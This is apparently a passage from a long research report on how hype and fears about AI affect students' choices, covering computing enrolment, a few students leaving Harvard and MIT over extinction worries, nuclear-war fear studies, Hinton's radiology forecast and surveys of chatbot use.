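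Some students who would once have taken computer science now take new data science degrees, and in a count by subject this looks like lost interest in computing. US computing enrolment fell by about 85,000 in autumn 2025, counting undergraduates at four-year colleges and graduate students. Data science and analytics had nearly 80,000 students in total, built up over five years. If that total had grown by a third in the latest year, the gain would have been about 20,000 students, less than a quarter of the fall in computing. Switching to data science also does little to avoid AI, since the subject ranks beside computer science at the top of Light's exposure ranking.

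Some fall in computing enrolment was likely even without AI, after a decade of rapid growth. American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from about 56,000 in 2014 to 122,000 in 2024. Computing has boomed and slumped before, and the last long slump followed the dot-com crash of 2000. Earlier research on engineers and other students found that they respond to pay and job openings when they enrol. They graduate years later, so a boom can end in a glut of graduates, which discourages new students. The Next Web noted that computing enrolment in 2025-26 was still above its 2022 level. The end of a boom fits the first year's drop better than the second, since the decline has sped up while engineering, which leads to many similar employers, has kept growing.

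None of these causes seems big enough to explain the decline alone. The drop in junior jobs after a long boom probably explains more of it than international students or data science do, because enrolment also fell among home students in two countries. AI may well have caused some of the drop in junior jobs, in which case the job market and AI explanations overlap.

### Why counts can't separate talk from the job market

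Enrolment records don't separate the effect of the job market from the effect of public talk about AI. A student who chooses nursing after watching a cousin send off 200 applications for programming jobs looks the same in the records as one who chooses it after reading a company chief's forecast that those jobs will be scarce. Timing doesn't separate the two causes either, because junior software job adverts and media coverage of ChatGPT both changed in the same few weeks at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The causes also affect each other, because journalists report on the lack of vacancies, and an employer who reads that AI will soon do junior work may put off hiring.

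Application dates can sometimes show that a particular statement came too late to affect applicants' choices. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs appeared on 28 May 2025. Nearly all British 18-year-old applicants apply by a deadline in January, and in 2026 only 2% of them applied between that deadline and the end of June, according to Smart and Richards. If 2025 was similar, most of the 18-year-olds behind that year's 9% fall in computing had applied months before the forecast, so it had very little chance to influence them. Earlier talk or the job market could have influenced them. The forecast could have contributed to the falls of 2026, along with everything else that happened in between.

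Subjects where the talk and the jobs moved in different directions would help separate their effects. Swiss apprenticeships come close, because searches fell while vacancies held up. British law is a possible contrasting example, since applications have risen despite much talk about AI and office work. A researcher could also compare regions with equally weak job markets but different local news. None of the analyses here does this, and students in different regions may see the same social media posts, which would weaken the comparison.

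Enrolment records give a little more evidence about the claims that aren't about jobs. If many students gave up on study because they expected extinction, or a future where nobody needs to work, total enrolment should fall. Instead, American enrolment in autumn 2026 was 0.2% higher than a year before, and the share of British 18-year-olds who applied to university rose from 41.2% to 41.4%. A small effect wouldn't show up in these counts, though. American colleges took in about 2.5 million new students in autumn 2025. If one person in a thousand had stayed away because they expected the world to end, the intake would have fallen by 2,500, which is less than it changes in an ordinary year.

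## Students who changed their lives over fear of extinction

Far too few students have left college over fear of human extinction to show up in enrolment records. The evidence about them comes from interviews and from what they and their friends have written. The best-known cases come from a Forbes report published on 6 August 2025 about students at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

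Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later dropped out. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, in an interview quoted in Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She thought that the way developers are working towards AGI would lead to extinction in a large majority of scenarios. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 extinction statement, and had no plans to return to MIT. She also left because she had hoped to meet people who wanted to make AI safe and was apparently disappointed, and because she expected her future to lie "out in the real world". Her forum profile lists issues of the Center's newsletter that she posted as late as April 2026, so she seems to have stuck with the work.

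Adam Kaufman left Harvard, where he was studying physics and computer science, for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to *No Fate But What We Make*, a post on the elmerdata.ai blog, he works there full-time on preventing AI from behaving deceptively.

Both moved into jobs meant to reduce the danger, as Witte's model predicts for people who believe they can help. Someone sure of extinction would have little reason to spend the time left trying to prevent it.

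### A short life or a short career

The Forbes report also quoted Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club. He argued that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year taken from a short career. This argument doesn't depend on extinction. In August 2025 he thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. On that forecast, one more year of study uses up about 18% of the working time a student has left, compared with 2.5% of an ordinary 40-year career.

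Jurković's argument is a forecast of job losses, and it would hold even if automation made everybody rich. Convincing evidence that developers can control advanced AI would remove Blair's main fear but would not affect Jurković's argument. A news story that groups both under "fear of AGI" may therefore make extinction look like a more common motive than it is.

Other students drop out because they see an opportunity. Landymore mentions that many were leaving at the time to join AI start-ups. They may feel the same hurry as Jurković, but they expect AI to make their careers.

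Jurković himself graduated. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, he writes that when he arrived at Harvard he expected AGI in 20 years, and by his final year he expected it in three. He would probably have left by his third year to work on AI safety, but he was an international student and needed a degree to stay in the United States. So he designed his own major and avoided nearly all time-consuming courses, which he estimates freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. He now thinks he overcorrected a bit, because his current work needs more advanced statistics than he studied.

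A Canadian computer science graduate who commented on the post also expected that AI might well end in disaster soon, but had finished the degree, partly because leaving would have been hard to explain to family. The graduate had also taken courses such as Japanese for fun, wanting to split the time left between helping and enjoying it.

### Whether leaving is a good idea

Some of the most cautious advice about dropping out comes from people who take extinction seriously. When friends asked Jurković whether they should drop out, he asked, "Drop out to do what?" He was enthusiastic if they had a full-time job in AI safety and hesitant if they planned to study alone and look for one. He calls college "a great waiting room" because students can keep applying for jobs without leaving a gap in their CVs. In February 2025, an undergraduate asked for advice on a forum for effective altruists, who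 try to do as much good as they can. One reply to the post, *How do I plan my life*, strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out without an excellent alternative.

In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student in Atlanta listed reasons to leave college, including short timelines, the quality of the teaching, and the distance from Berkeley and Washington, where most AI safety work happens. Reasons to stay included immaturity and the difficulty of the subject, which might reward a few years spent on fundamentals. Staying enrolled would not have meant getting a full education, because the student had already gone from about 65% of full effort in the first semester to 40% in the second and planned to take only one class in the next.

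One reader replied that a degree is good insurance in case AI takes longer to change the world, and that college had been so much fun that the reader often wished to go back. The insurance argument seems strong, since the student admits that the belief in short timelines is "pretty unprincipled". The point about fun holds even if the timelines are right, because someone who may have only a few years left has more reason to spend them well, and for many people college is a good way to do that.

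Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, disputed the forecasts. He told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years because developers hadn't solved core problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and reasoning errors. He also thought outright extinction was a little far-fetched. His forecast runs until August 2030 and could still prove right, but his point about reasoning errors looks much weaker now. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy and its ability to hack and to speed up AI research. In November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and computer checks confirmed the proof, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning errors are still a basic barrier.

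This progress supports Jurković's argument more directly than Blair's fear. An AI that can do research is closer to replacing researchers, but whether it would kill anyone depends on whether people can control it. If Blair is alive in 2027, when a four-year degree would have ended, that also won't show her fear was mistaken, because she said only that she *might* not be alive.

Even people who follow AI closely change their minds about when AGI will arrive. Around the end of 2024, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurković estimated a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, defining AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In February 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. In a note added to the piece on 17 November 2026, he returned to about the end of 2027, mainly because of a report by the evaluator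 METR on AI research at Anthropic. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2024 will graduate in spring 2028, after the 2027 date but well before the 2029 one. Such changes are a good reason to take a leave of absence, where a college allows it, instead of dropping out.

### How many students have left

The only count comes from Jurković, who writes that around ten students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years and that he expects many more. His estimate is informal, and although he knows the local AI safety community well, he could have missed students outside it. He also counts students who left for his kind of reason together with those who left for Blair's. Harvard and MIT alone have more than 10,000 undergraduates, so even if all ten students came from those two universities, about one in 3,000 left each year. Jurković also counts more than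 100 Boston students who are considering work on AI safety, so most students who take the danger seriously enough to think about working on it have evidently stayed in college.

Later accounts made the departures sound much more common. *No Fate But What We Make* describes a "rare dropout wave" but names only Blair and Kaufman. Hooper, in *The MIT and Harvard Exodus*, writes of a "growing number" of students and a "quiet revolution" in the dropout statistics, but he cites no such statistics and links only to the Forbes report. Ten people in three years, up from roughly none, could fairly be called a growing number, but not a wave or an exodus.

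The students' beliefs also changed in the retelling. In Landymore's headline, Blair says that AGI *will* kill everyone before she can graduate. Hooper writes that for these students even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies the gamble, which is a very different belief from Blair's "large majority of the scenarios". He makes a better point when he says that dropping out to work on AI safety is much easier with family money and MIT's name on a CV, and that most students need the degree. Jurković's visa shows that a student can be convinced by the argument and still be unable to act on it.

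### What Harvard students thought in 2024

The worry itself was much more common than leaving. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, invited all Harvard undergraduates to take part in April 2024. They received 326 responses and kept the 273 that passed a reading check. About 40% agreed with the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. (*No Fate But What We Make* turns this into half.)

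People can agree that the world should make a risk a priority without expecting to die from it. When the students described their biggest concerns about AI in their own words, job loss came up 44 times and extinction nine times. Overreliance on AI, misinformation, misuse and inequality also came up more often than extinction. The national polls show the same gap between prompted and unprompted answers.

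Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have chosen the class. Of all respondents, 20% said AI had influenced their choice of courses and about 55% said it had changed how they thought about their careers, but they could have been thinking of jobs as easily as extinction.

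The respondents were representative by gender and year of study, but computer science students were overrepresented. Two of the four researchers, including Jurković, belonged to Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Students who care about AI were also probably more likely to open the survey, so the true share who agreed with the statement may have been below 40%. The survey covered only one very selective university and is more than two years old, so it predates most of the events that have made extinction a more familiar subject.

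### Groups that turn worry into work

Blair and Kaufman had somewhere to go partly because of a deliberate effort. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) describes how a foundation began to prioritise existential risks from AI in 2016, then set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join top companies and press for change from inside. In the year and a half to mid-2023, AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe.

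The groups at MIT and Harvard are still active. The student edwardf8, who attended their joint workshop in 2026, explains in *Are we cooked?* that such events surround people who have joined reading groups at their own colleges with others who share their interest. Most of the groups' money comes from funders linked to effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy. Jurković thinks friends also matter a great deal. He counts the ten seconds he spent on a message telling a friend to apply to MATS, an AI safety research programme, among the most useful of his life.

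Students in these groups hear the extinction warning along with an offer of training, company and sometimes a job. In Witte's terms, the groups raise efficacy as well as threat. The Boston cases therefore can't isolate the warning's effect, and a student who reads the same warning at a college without such a group may respond differently. The groups also attract people who were already worried, such as Jurković, who came to Harvard wanting to reduce existential risks.

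Some of the advice in these circles allows for the possibility that AGI is far off. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* recommends immediately useful skills if AGI is close and foundations that build up over time if it's further off, and says a person can mix the two. Most ordinary degrees already offer some of both.

### Fear of nuclear war in the 1980s

Young people have lived with a widely publicised threat of extinction before, from nuclear war. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviews research on how they saw that threat, including the results below.

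| Who took part | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16,662 to 18,924 US high-school seniors each year | 1976 to 1982 | The share who thought nuclear or biological annihilation would probably come in their lifetime rose from 23% to 35% of boys and from 20% to 36% of girls |
| 514 US teenagers | 1984 | 49% said the possibility of nuclear war had some influence on how they planned for the future; 25% called the influence serious |
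| Over 1,000 Toronto pupils | 1984 | 24% admitted some or a lot of desire to live only for today |
| 31 Boston-area adolescents, in interviews | not stated | Some planned to move away from cities; a few had decided not to have children |

These effects are large if the answers can be taken at face value. But Beardslee found little evidence about what young people did, because nobody had studied it. Their life plans, at least, seem to have stayed fairly conventional. *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors*, which draws on surveys of US seniors from 1975 to 1984, reports that most still planned and hoped for marriage, children and material well-being. As their worry about nuclear war grew, they also gave more importance to job security, status and income, which would be surprising if they had stopped believing in the future.

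*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* found that young people tended to decide that nuclear war wasn't an imminent problem rather than become fatalistic, which may have been their way of coping. Adults did something similar. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed surveys in which people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet they seldom worried about it, and Fiske summarised their behaviour as "Most people do nothing."

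Saving is the one area where researchers did look for an effect on behaviour. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) started from the idea that people save less when they expect a shorter future, which Chow and colleagues later applied to AI. An early version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), found a large effect on private saving in the United States but did not treat the tests as conclusive. It also suggested that fear of nuclear war might reduce investment in human capital, including education.

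Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. A country's private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of its people who thought a world war likely, after allowing for other influences on saving. This estimate seems too large. It implies that American saving should have risen by about nine percentage points between 1983 and 1989, when the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% to 29%. Countries where more people feared war probably differed in other ways that Slemrod couldn't measure.

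*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used two 1990 telephone surveys of Americans. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. A generally gloomy person might still both expect war and see no point in saving, so the fear may not have caused all of the difference.

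The comparison with AI works best for the majority. Nuclear war, like extinction by AI, was an abstract danger that experts disagreed about and teenagers could do almost nothing to prevent. If AI follows the same pattern, many young people will tell pollsters that extinction is likely, some will save a little less, and nearly all will keep planning careers and families.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for students like Blair and Kaufman. A frightened nineteen-year-old in 1983 could join a protest, but no well-funded network offered training and jobs to students who wanted to prevent nuclear war from inside the weapons industry. Nuclear weapons also didn't threaten to replace workers, so students had no separate reason to rush into work. Both differences should make AI change more careers than the bomb did. But everybody knew that nuclear weapons could destroy cities,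 while many people doubt that a superintelligence will ever exist, which makes the AI warning easier to dismiss.

### Distress and fatalism

Young people who expect a catastrophe often feel worse, although it's hard to tell which comes first. *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war* (Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger, 1987) found that among 270 adolescents in the American Midwest, those who felt most threatened were also the most pessimistic about their own futures. A Finnish study, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004), gives better evidence because it followed people over time. It surveyed adolescents with an average age of about 17 just before the Gulf War of 1991 and traced many of them five years later. Those who had feared nuclear war were more likely to have developed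 a common mental disorder. However, only 47% of the 1,493 respondents had agreed to the follow-up, and strong fear at 17 might be an early sign of an anxious temperament rather than a cause of later illness.

Fear and hopelessness are also different. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* measured concern about nuclear war and despair separately and found little correlation between them. Concern was associated with an interest in government and a belief that one can influence politics, while despair was associated with low self-esteem, political alienation and poor mental health. In Toronto, the most fearful pupils thought more about their personal futures than others did and felt more able to influence politics. Some of the pupils who said they weren't anxious at all expressed the most helplessness and the least interest in planning ahead.

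People who act on their fears can also be distressed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, nearly a quarter of the Czech university students studied in *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* took precautions against a nuclear accident, such as finding the nearest shelter or storing food. Students who feared nuclear war more also tended to have more depression and anxiety. Jurković describes friends at Harvard who discussed whether to carry iodine in case tensions got out of control as AGI approached, then talked about which dining halls had mice. He found it "sanity-preserving" to spend time with people who shared his expectations.

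In 2024 Hirabayashi and colleagues recommended that Harvard set up support groups for students troubled by AI. Such groups would suit people who want to talk about their fears. But if the Toronto results apply to AI, the students who most need help may be among those who say AI doesn't bother them, and they are unlikely to attend.

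## What happened after medical students were told AI would replace radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later signed the extinction statement, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. This famous forecast was about job losses in a single profession. Unlike most warnings of extinction, from bombs or from AI, it came with dates on which people could check it, and both dates have now passed.

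### What Hinton said, and what he says now

Hinton spoke on 27 October 2016 at a conference that Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme, held at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious that in five years deep learning is going to do better". (Deep learning is the method behind most modern AI, in which a program learns from many examples.) He added that "it might be ten years", which put the deadline at October 2021 or October 2026.

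The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge how well a program can read a scan, but whether to stop training radiologists also depends on what else they do, how many scans patients need and what hospitals will let a machine decide. The advice had some logic because training takes so long. An American who started medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025, four years after the earlier deadline.

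In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. *The New Republic* reports that he now expects AI to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years.

He went further in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called it a bad prediction and said he had been "way early". He had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had found work just interpreting scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. He also recalled the remark as part of a hospital lecture, not a public statement. He may have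 said the same thing at a hospital, but the video of the remark is from the conference.

### What medical students told surveys

Gong, Nugent and colleagues (2019) surveyed students at Canada's 17 medical schools in March 2018 for *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty*, and 322 replied. Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce the demand for them. Among students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, one in six would not consider it because AI made them anxious. That is probably about 14 people, since 70 respondents (22%) still ranked it first. When Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2020) surveyed 476 students in Saudi Arabia a year later for *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, only 7% put radiology first, so the Canadian survey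 may have attracted students already interested in the subject.

Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, surveyed 484 students at 19 of the 34 UK medical schools. About 49% agreed that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology, and 27% disagreed. The 49% is much higher than the Canadian one in six, but the Canadian figure is a better guide to how many applicants the field might lose, because the British question was answered by all the students, including those who would never have become radiologists. A future surgeon whose interest in radiology had dropped from slight to none could honestly agree.

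*Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*, a survey across 32 American medical schools, also found that AI had deterred one in six of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice. Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* describes another American survey, in which nearly half of more than 150 members of radiology interest groups were less enthusiastic about radiology because of AI. Spanish students were less swayed. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 10% of 281 students said that AI would change their choice of specialty, 34% said perhaps and 57% said no.

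Students who knew more about AI tended to be less worried. In Canada, students who were confident that they understood AI were less anxious, as were those who had spent significant time around radiology. Confidence is a poor measure of knowledge, however. In Britain, the 45 students who had received some teaching on AI were more willing than the rest to consider radiology. None of that teaching was compulsory, so students who already wanted to be radiologists may have sought it out, as Sit and colleagues acknowledge. In the Spanish survey, students willing to choose radiology hesitated more because of AI than the others did, perhaps because the others were not considering radiology anyway.

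The fear must have come mostly from talk about AI, because Britain had an acute shortage of radiologists when Sit and colleagues did their survey. Computing students who worry about AI, by contrast, may be reacting to a shortage of junior jobs. Sit and colleagues blame the fear on prominent computer scientists and investors, helped by the popular media. They didn't ask students what they had read or heard, but they cite a German study in which students said they had learned about AI from the mainstream media, not from their university.

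By 2026 the fear seems to have faded, at least in Canada. RT Medical describes a new survey of 401 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Of these, 2.5% said AI was extremely influential in their choice of specialty, 57% said it had a slight or moderate influence, and 35% said it had none. We can't tell how far the fear has fallen since 2018, because the residents had already chosen and the question was different.

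### Who applied and who got a place

In the United States, new doctors compete for hospital training places, called residencies, through an annual *match*. Applicants and programmes rank each other, and an algorithm pairs them. The table covers diagnostic radiology and combines the official record, NRMP's *Main Match Results and Data 2026* (2026), with figures from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors.

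| Match year | Places offered | Left unfilled by the match | Places per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 | 55 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 | 61 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 | 64 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 | 60 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 | 50 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 | 52 |
| 2025 | 1,236 | 20 | 57 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 | about 62 |

Hinton's remark had no visible effect at first. Radiology became much harder to get into between 2016 and 2018, according to *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues. The figures in the table imply that the number of applicants then fell by roughly a tenth, from about 2,000 in 2018 to about 1,800 in 2020, in the same years that students were telling researchers that AI had put them off. The drop is close enough to one in six to suggest that some of these students were sincere.

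By 2023 the number of applicants had recovered to about 2,350, more than in 2018, and the match filled every place. Even in 2020 it had left only 3% of places empty, and hospitals can fill leftover places in a second round.

The number of applicants to radiology has fallen again since 2023. By the 2026 match it was down 15.5%, compared with only about 2% for residencies in all specialties. The timing fits a reaction to AI, because most people in the record class of 2023 had applied in the autumn of 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But radiology programmes also introduced *preference signalling* around then. Applicants can now mark a limited number of programmes as their top choices, which makes a half-hearted application less likely to succeed and may have discouraged people who were applying to radiology as a backup. Students may also have been put off by how hard it had become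 to get in. In the latest year, radiology lost 3.8% of its applicants, compared with 6% across all specialties.

The students who get radiology places come from much the same group as before. Among final-year students at American MD schools who took part in the match, 3.9% got a place in diagnostic radiology in both 2022 and 2026. But as with other selective courses, interest can fall without changing that figure.

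There may also have been a small shift within the field toward interventional radiology, whose doctors treat patients directly, using live images to guide needles and catheters. Applicants for training that includes this work rose from 409 in 2022 to 512 in 2026. Students worried about AI might well prefer hands-on work, but the number of training places grew even faster than the number of applicants, which could explain the rise by itself.

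### Jobs and pay

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. He described a huge shortage, "the exact opposite of this prediction". The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. But Mayo is only one hospital, and a famous one, so it may have grown by taking business from its rivals.

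Gans quotes an article by Deena Mousa, who found that radiology vacancy rates were at record highs in 2025 and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so the real gain was much smaller, but pay in a declining profession would not normally outpace inflation.

About 10,400 doctors matched into diagnostic radiology residencies from 2018 to 2026. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have trained none of them as radiologists, and the shortage would be far worse.

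### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to Mousa. They spend the rest supervising examinations, checking what other doctors have ordered, explaining results to those doctors, teaching, and sometimes talking to patients. The labour economist David Autor told the *New York Times* that people who predict AI will take jobs often underestimate how complex the work is (reproduced in New Savanna, 2025).

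Demand for scans can also grow when they become cheaper to read. Hinton now gives this as the first reason he was wrong. Suppose reading takes up a third of the time a radiologist spends on each scan, and AI halves the reading time. Each scan then takes a sixth less of the radiologist's time, so a 20% rise in scans is enough to keep every radiologist busy. If AI did all of the reading, the number of scans would have to rise by 50%. Part of the growth has nothing to do with price, and RT Medical (2026) attributes the demand to an ageing population and more CT and MRI scans per patient.

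The software was also narrower than Hinton expected. Most of the systems Mousa describes look for one condition in one kind of image, such as nodules in a CT scan of the lungs. To cover even a small part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them and know when to use each. They do well where developers have plenty of clean, labelled images, but many conditions are too rare to provide enough. Good results on carefully chosen scans also don't show that a system will work in a busy hospital. Sit and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was still little evidence to support routine use.

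Regulation and liability also slowed the adoption of AI in radiology. In the United States, a developer who retrains an approved model needs new approval for it. Insurers are reluctant to cover diagnosis without a doctor, because a faulty program can harm more patients than a careless radiologist before anybody notices. Gans points out that this risk is real, so looser regulation wouldn't remove the problem.

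Some of these reasons will last longer than others. Wu (2026) reports in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that AI systems now help detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and that some write a preliminary interpretation or suggest a diagnosis. A system that can draft the report is much closer to what Hinton had in mind than one that only looks for lung nodules, so Mousa's 2025 argument that the software is too narrow to replace radiologists is already weaker. Radiologists' other tasks and the growing demand for scans are better reasons to expect the jobs to continue.

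Wu argues that people can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. The New Republic reports that inexperienced radiologists are more likely than experienced ones to agree with a mistaken AI reading. If AI improves enough to take over the easy scans, new doctors may get too little practice to catch its errors on the hard ones. That is a reason to train radiologists more thoroughly, though a hospital under pressure to save money might disagree.

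### What one specialty can show about others

What students said about being discouraged by AI didn't reliably predict how many people would train in radiology. One reason is that students can say AI makes a career less attractive and still choose it. Another is that places were limited. With nearly two applicants for every place, someone else takes the place that a frightened student gives up, much as Swiss firms still filled their apprenticeships. The surveys and records aren't exactly comparable, because two of the best-known surveys were Canadian and British while the records are American, but the American survey found the same proportion, one in six.

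Hinton says he was wrong about timing but not direction. That is fair for image analysis, since AI does read more scans every year, but it is a weaker defence of his advice. People who ignored the advice and started training in 2016 have qualified into a shortage, with high pay, and a forecast that is right about 2040 would not have helped them. Timing matters less to somebody starting medical school now, who would qualify in about 2035 and might work until the 2060s. Hinton now estimates that AI will match radiologists at reading scans around the time this student qualifies. The student would then have to judge whether the rest of the job is enough to make a living from, and Hinton says he doesn't know. A forecast whose date keeps moving is also very hard to prove wrong, as The New Republic complains.

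Gans is more hopeful. He writes that people used to call radiologists the canary in the coal mine, and since the canary is alive, we should be more confident that AI will not displace other workers. But a canary is useful because gas affects it before the miners, and radiologists may be harder to replace than most people who work at a screen. The law requires a licence, an error can kill somebody, and patients' need for scans keeps growing.

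Software and writing have few of these protections. A company can use code or advertising copy from an AI system the same day, without anyone's approval, and a mistake usually does less harm than a missed tumour. Cheaper code could lead companies to order much more software, as cheaper readings led to more scans, but demand may not grow this way in every field. Hinton thinks call centres will need fewer people, because customers won't complain about their bills more often just because the calls are cheap to answer.

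Radiology and computing also differ in how student numbers are set. American hospitals decide how many radiologists to train, and they kept adding places while students worried. Most universities don't fix the number of computing places, so classes shrink when students lose interest, as has happened for two years. If the fear about programming proves as premature as the fear about radiology, there may be no other applicants to replace the students who were put off.

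## Whether hype and fear speed or slow the use of AI

More young Americans use chatbots than two years ago, although their mood about AI has soured. Gottfried and colleagues give rates of use by age. Use has grown even though fear and dislike of AI ought to change chatbot use sooner than they change degrees or careers, since a student can start or stop using a chatbot at any time.

| Age | Had used a chatbot, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 | Expect AI to harm society, 2026 |
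|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 48% |
| 30 to 49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 39% |
| 50 to 64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 35% |

Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up would count in 2024 but might not in 2026, so the real rise may be a little larger than the table shows.

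Growth among young people has also slowed. Use rose by 11 points among under-30s but by 20 among people in their 30s and 40s, who have almost caught up. ChatGPT use rose over the past year in every age group except the youngest. In Gallup's survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, 51% used AI at least weekly in early 2026, up four percentage points over the year according to the Walton Family Foundation (2026), which released the survey. Gallup treats the rise as no real change. Young people took up chatbots early, and their use has nearly levelled off while their mood has worsened. The worse mood may have caused the levelling off, or most of those who wanted a chatbot may already have been using one.

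Even so, many people use something they expect to do harm. If 66% of under-30s use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, at least 14% do both, and the true share is probably much higher. They may find chatbots too useful to give up or fear falling behind, or a teacher or employer may require them to use AI.

### Whether usefulness outweighs dislike

Among under-30s, 54% use chatbots to search for information, 27% for medical advice and 20% for emotional support. Of those with jobs, 41% use them for work. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% of all US adults say chatbots help their productivity and only 5% say chatbots hurt it. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so that 30% is roughly six in ten users.

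Students may be right that AI helps them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested this on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a small, selective college in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Randomly chosen groups could use AI, with ChatGPT already open on their screens, and the others could not. Everyone then took a test without AI.

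On an unaided test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. They were still 3.9 points ahead on another unaided test a week later. Students who had AI write for them seemed to have lost their advantage by then, but this group probably had fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to use AI that way. About 30% of the students who could use AI didn't, even though it was free and one click away.

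Perceived usefulness doesn't fully explain how much young people use AI. In Gallup's survey, the share who agreed that AI helps them work faster fell from 66% to 56% in a year, and the share who thought it speeds up learning fell from 53% to 46%, but use did not fall. Young people may keep using AI out of habit after their opinion of it drops, or the 56% who still think it helps them work faster may be enough to sustain weekly use by 51%.

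It's also consistent to use a chatbot and think AI is bad for the world. The benefit goes to the person who uses it, while any harm to society depends on what millions of people and a few companies do. A student who fears extinction doesn't make it less likely by writing an essay without AI. Warnings and promises about far more capable systems also give students little reason to use or avoid ChatGPT now.

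In Gottfried and colleagues' Pew survey, six in ten people who don't use chatbots named lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third named not knowing how to use them as a major reason. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year. However, Pew offered only five possible reasons, and none concerned jobs, extinction or harm to society, so people who avoid AI on principle had no obvious way to say so. Many of the non-users were also over 65, and their reasons may differ from those of a 20-year-old who refuses to use AI.

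### Fear of falling behind

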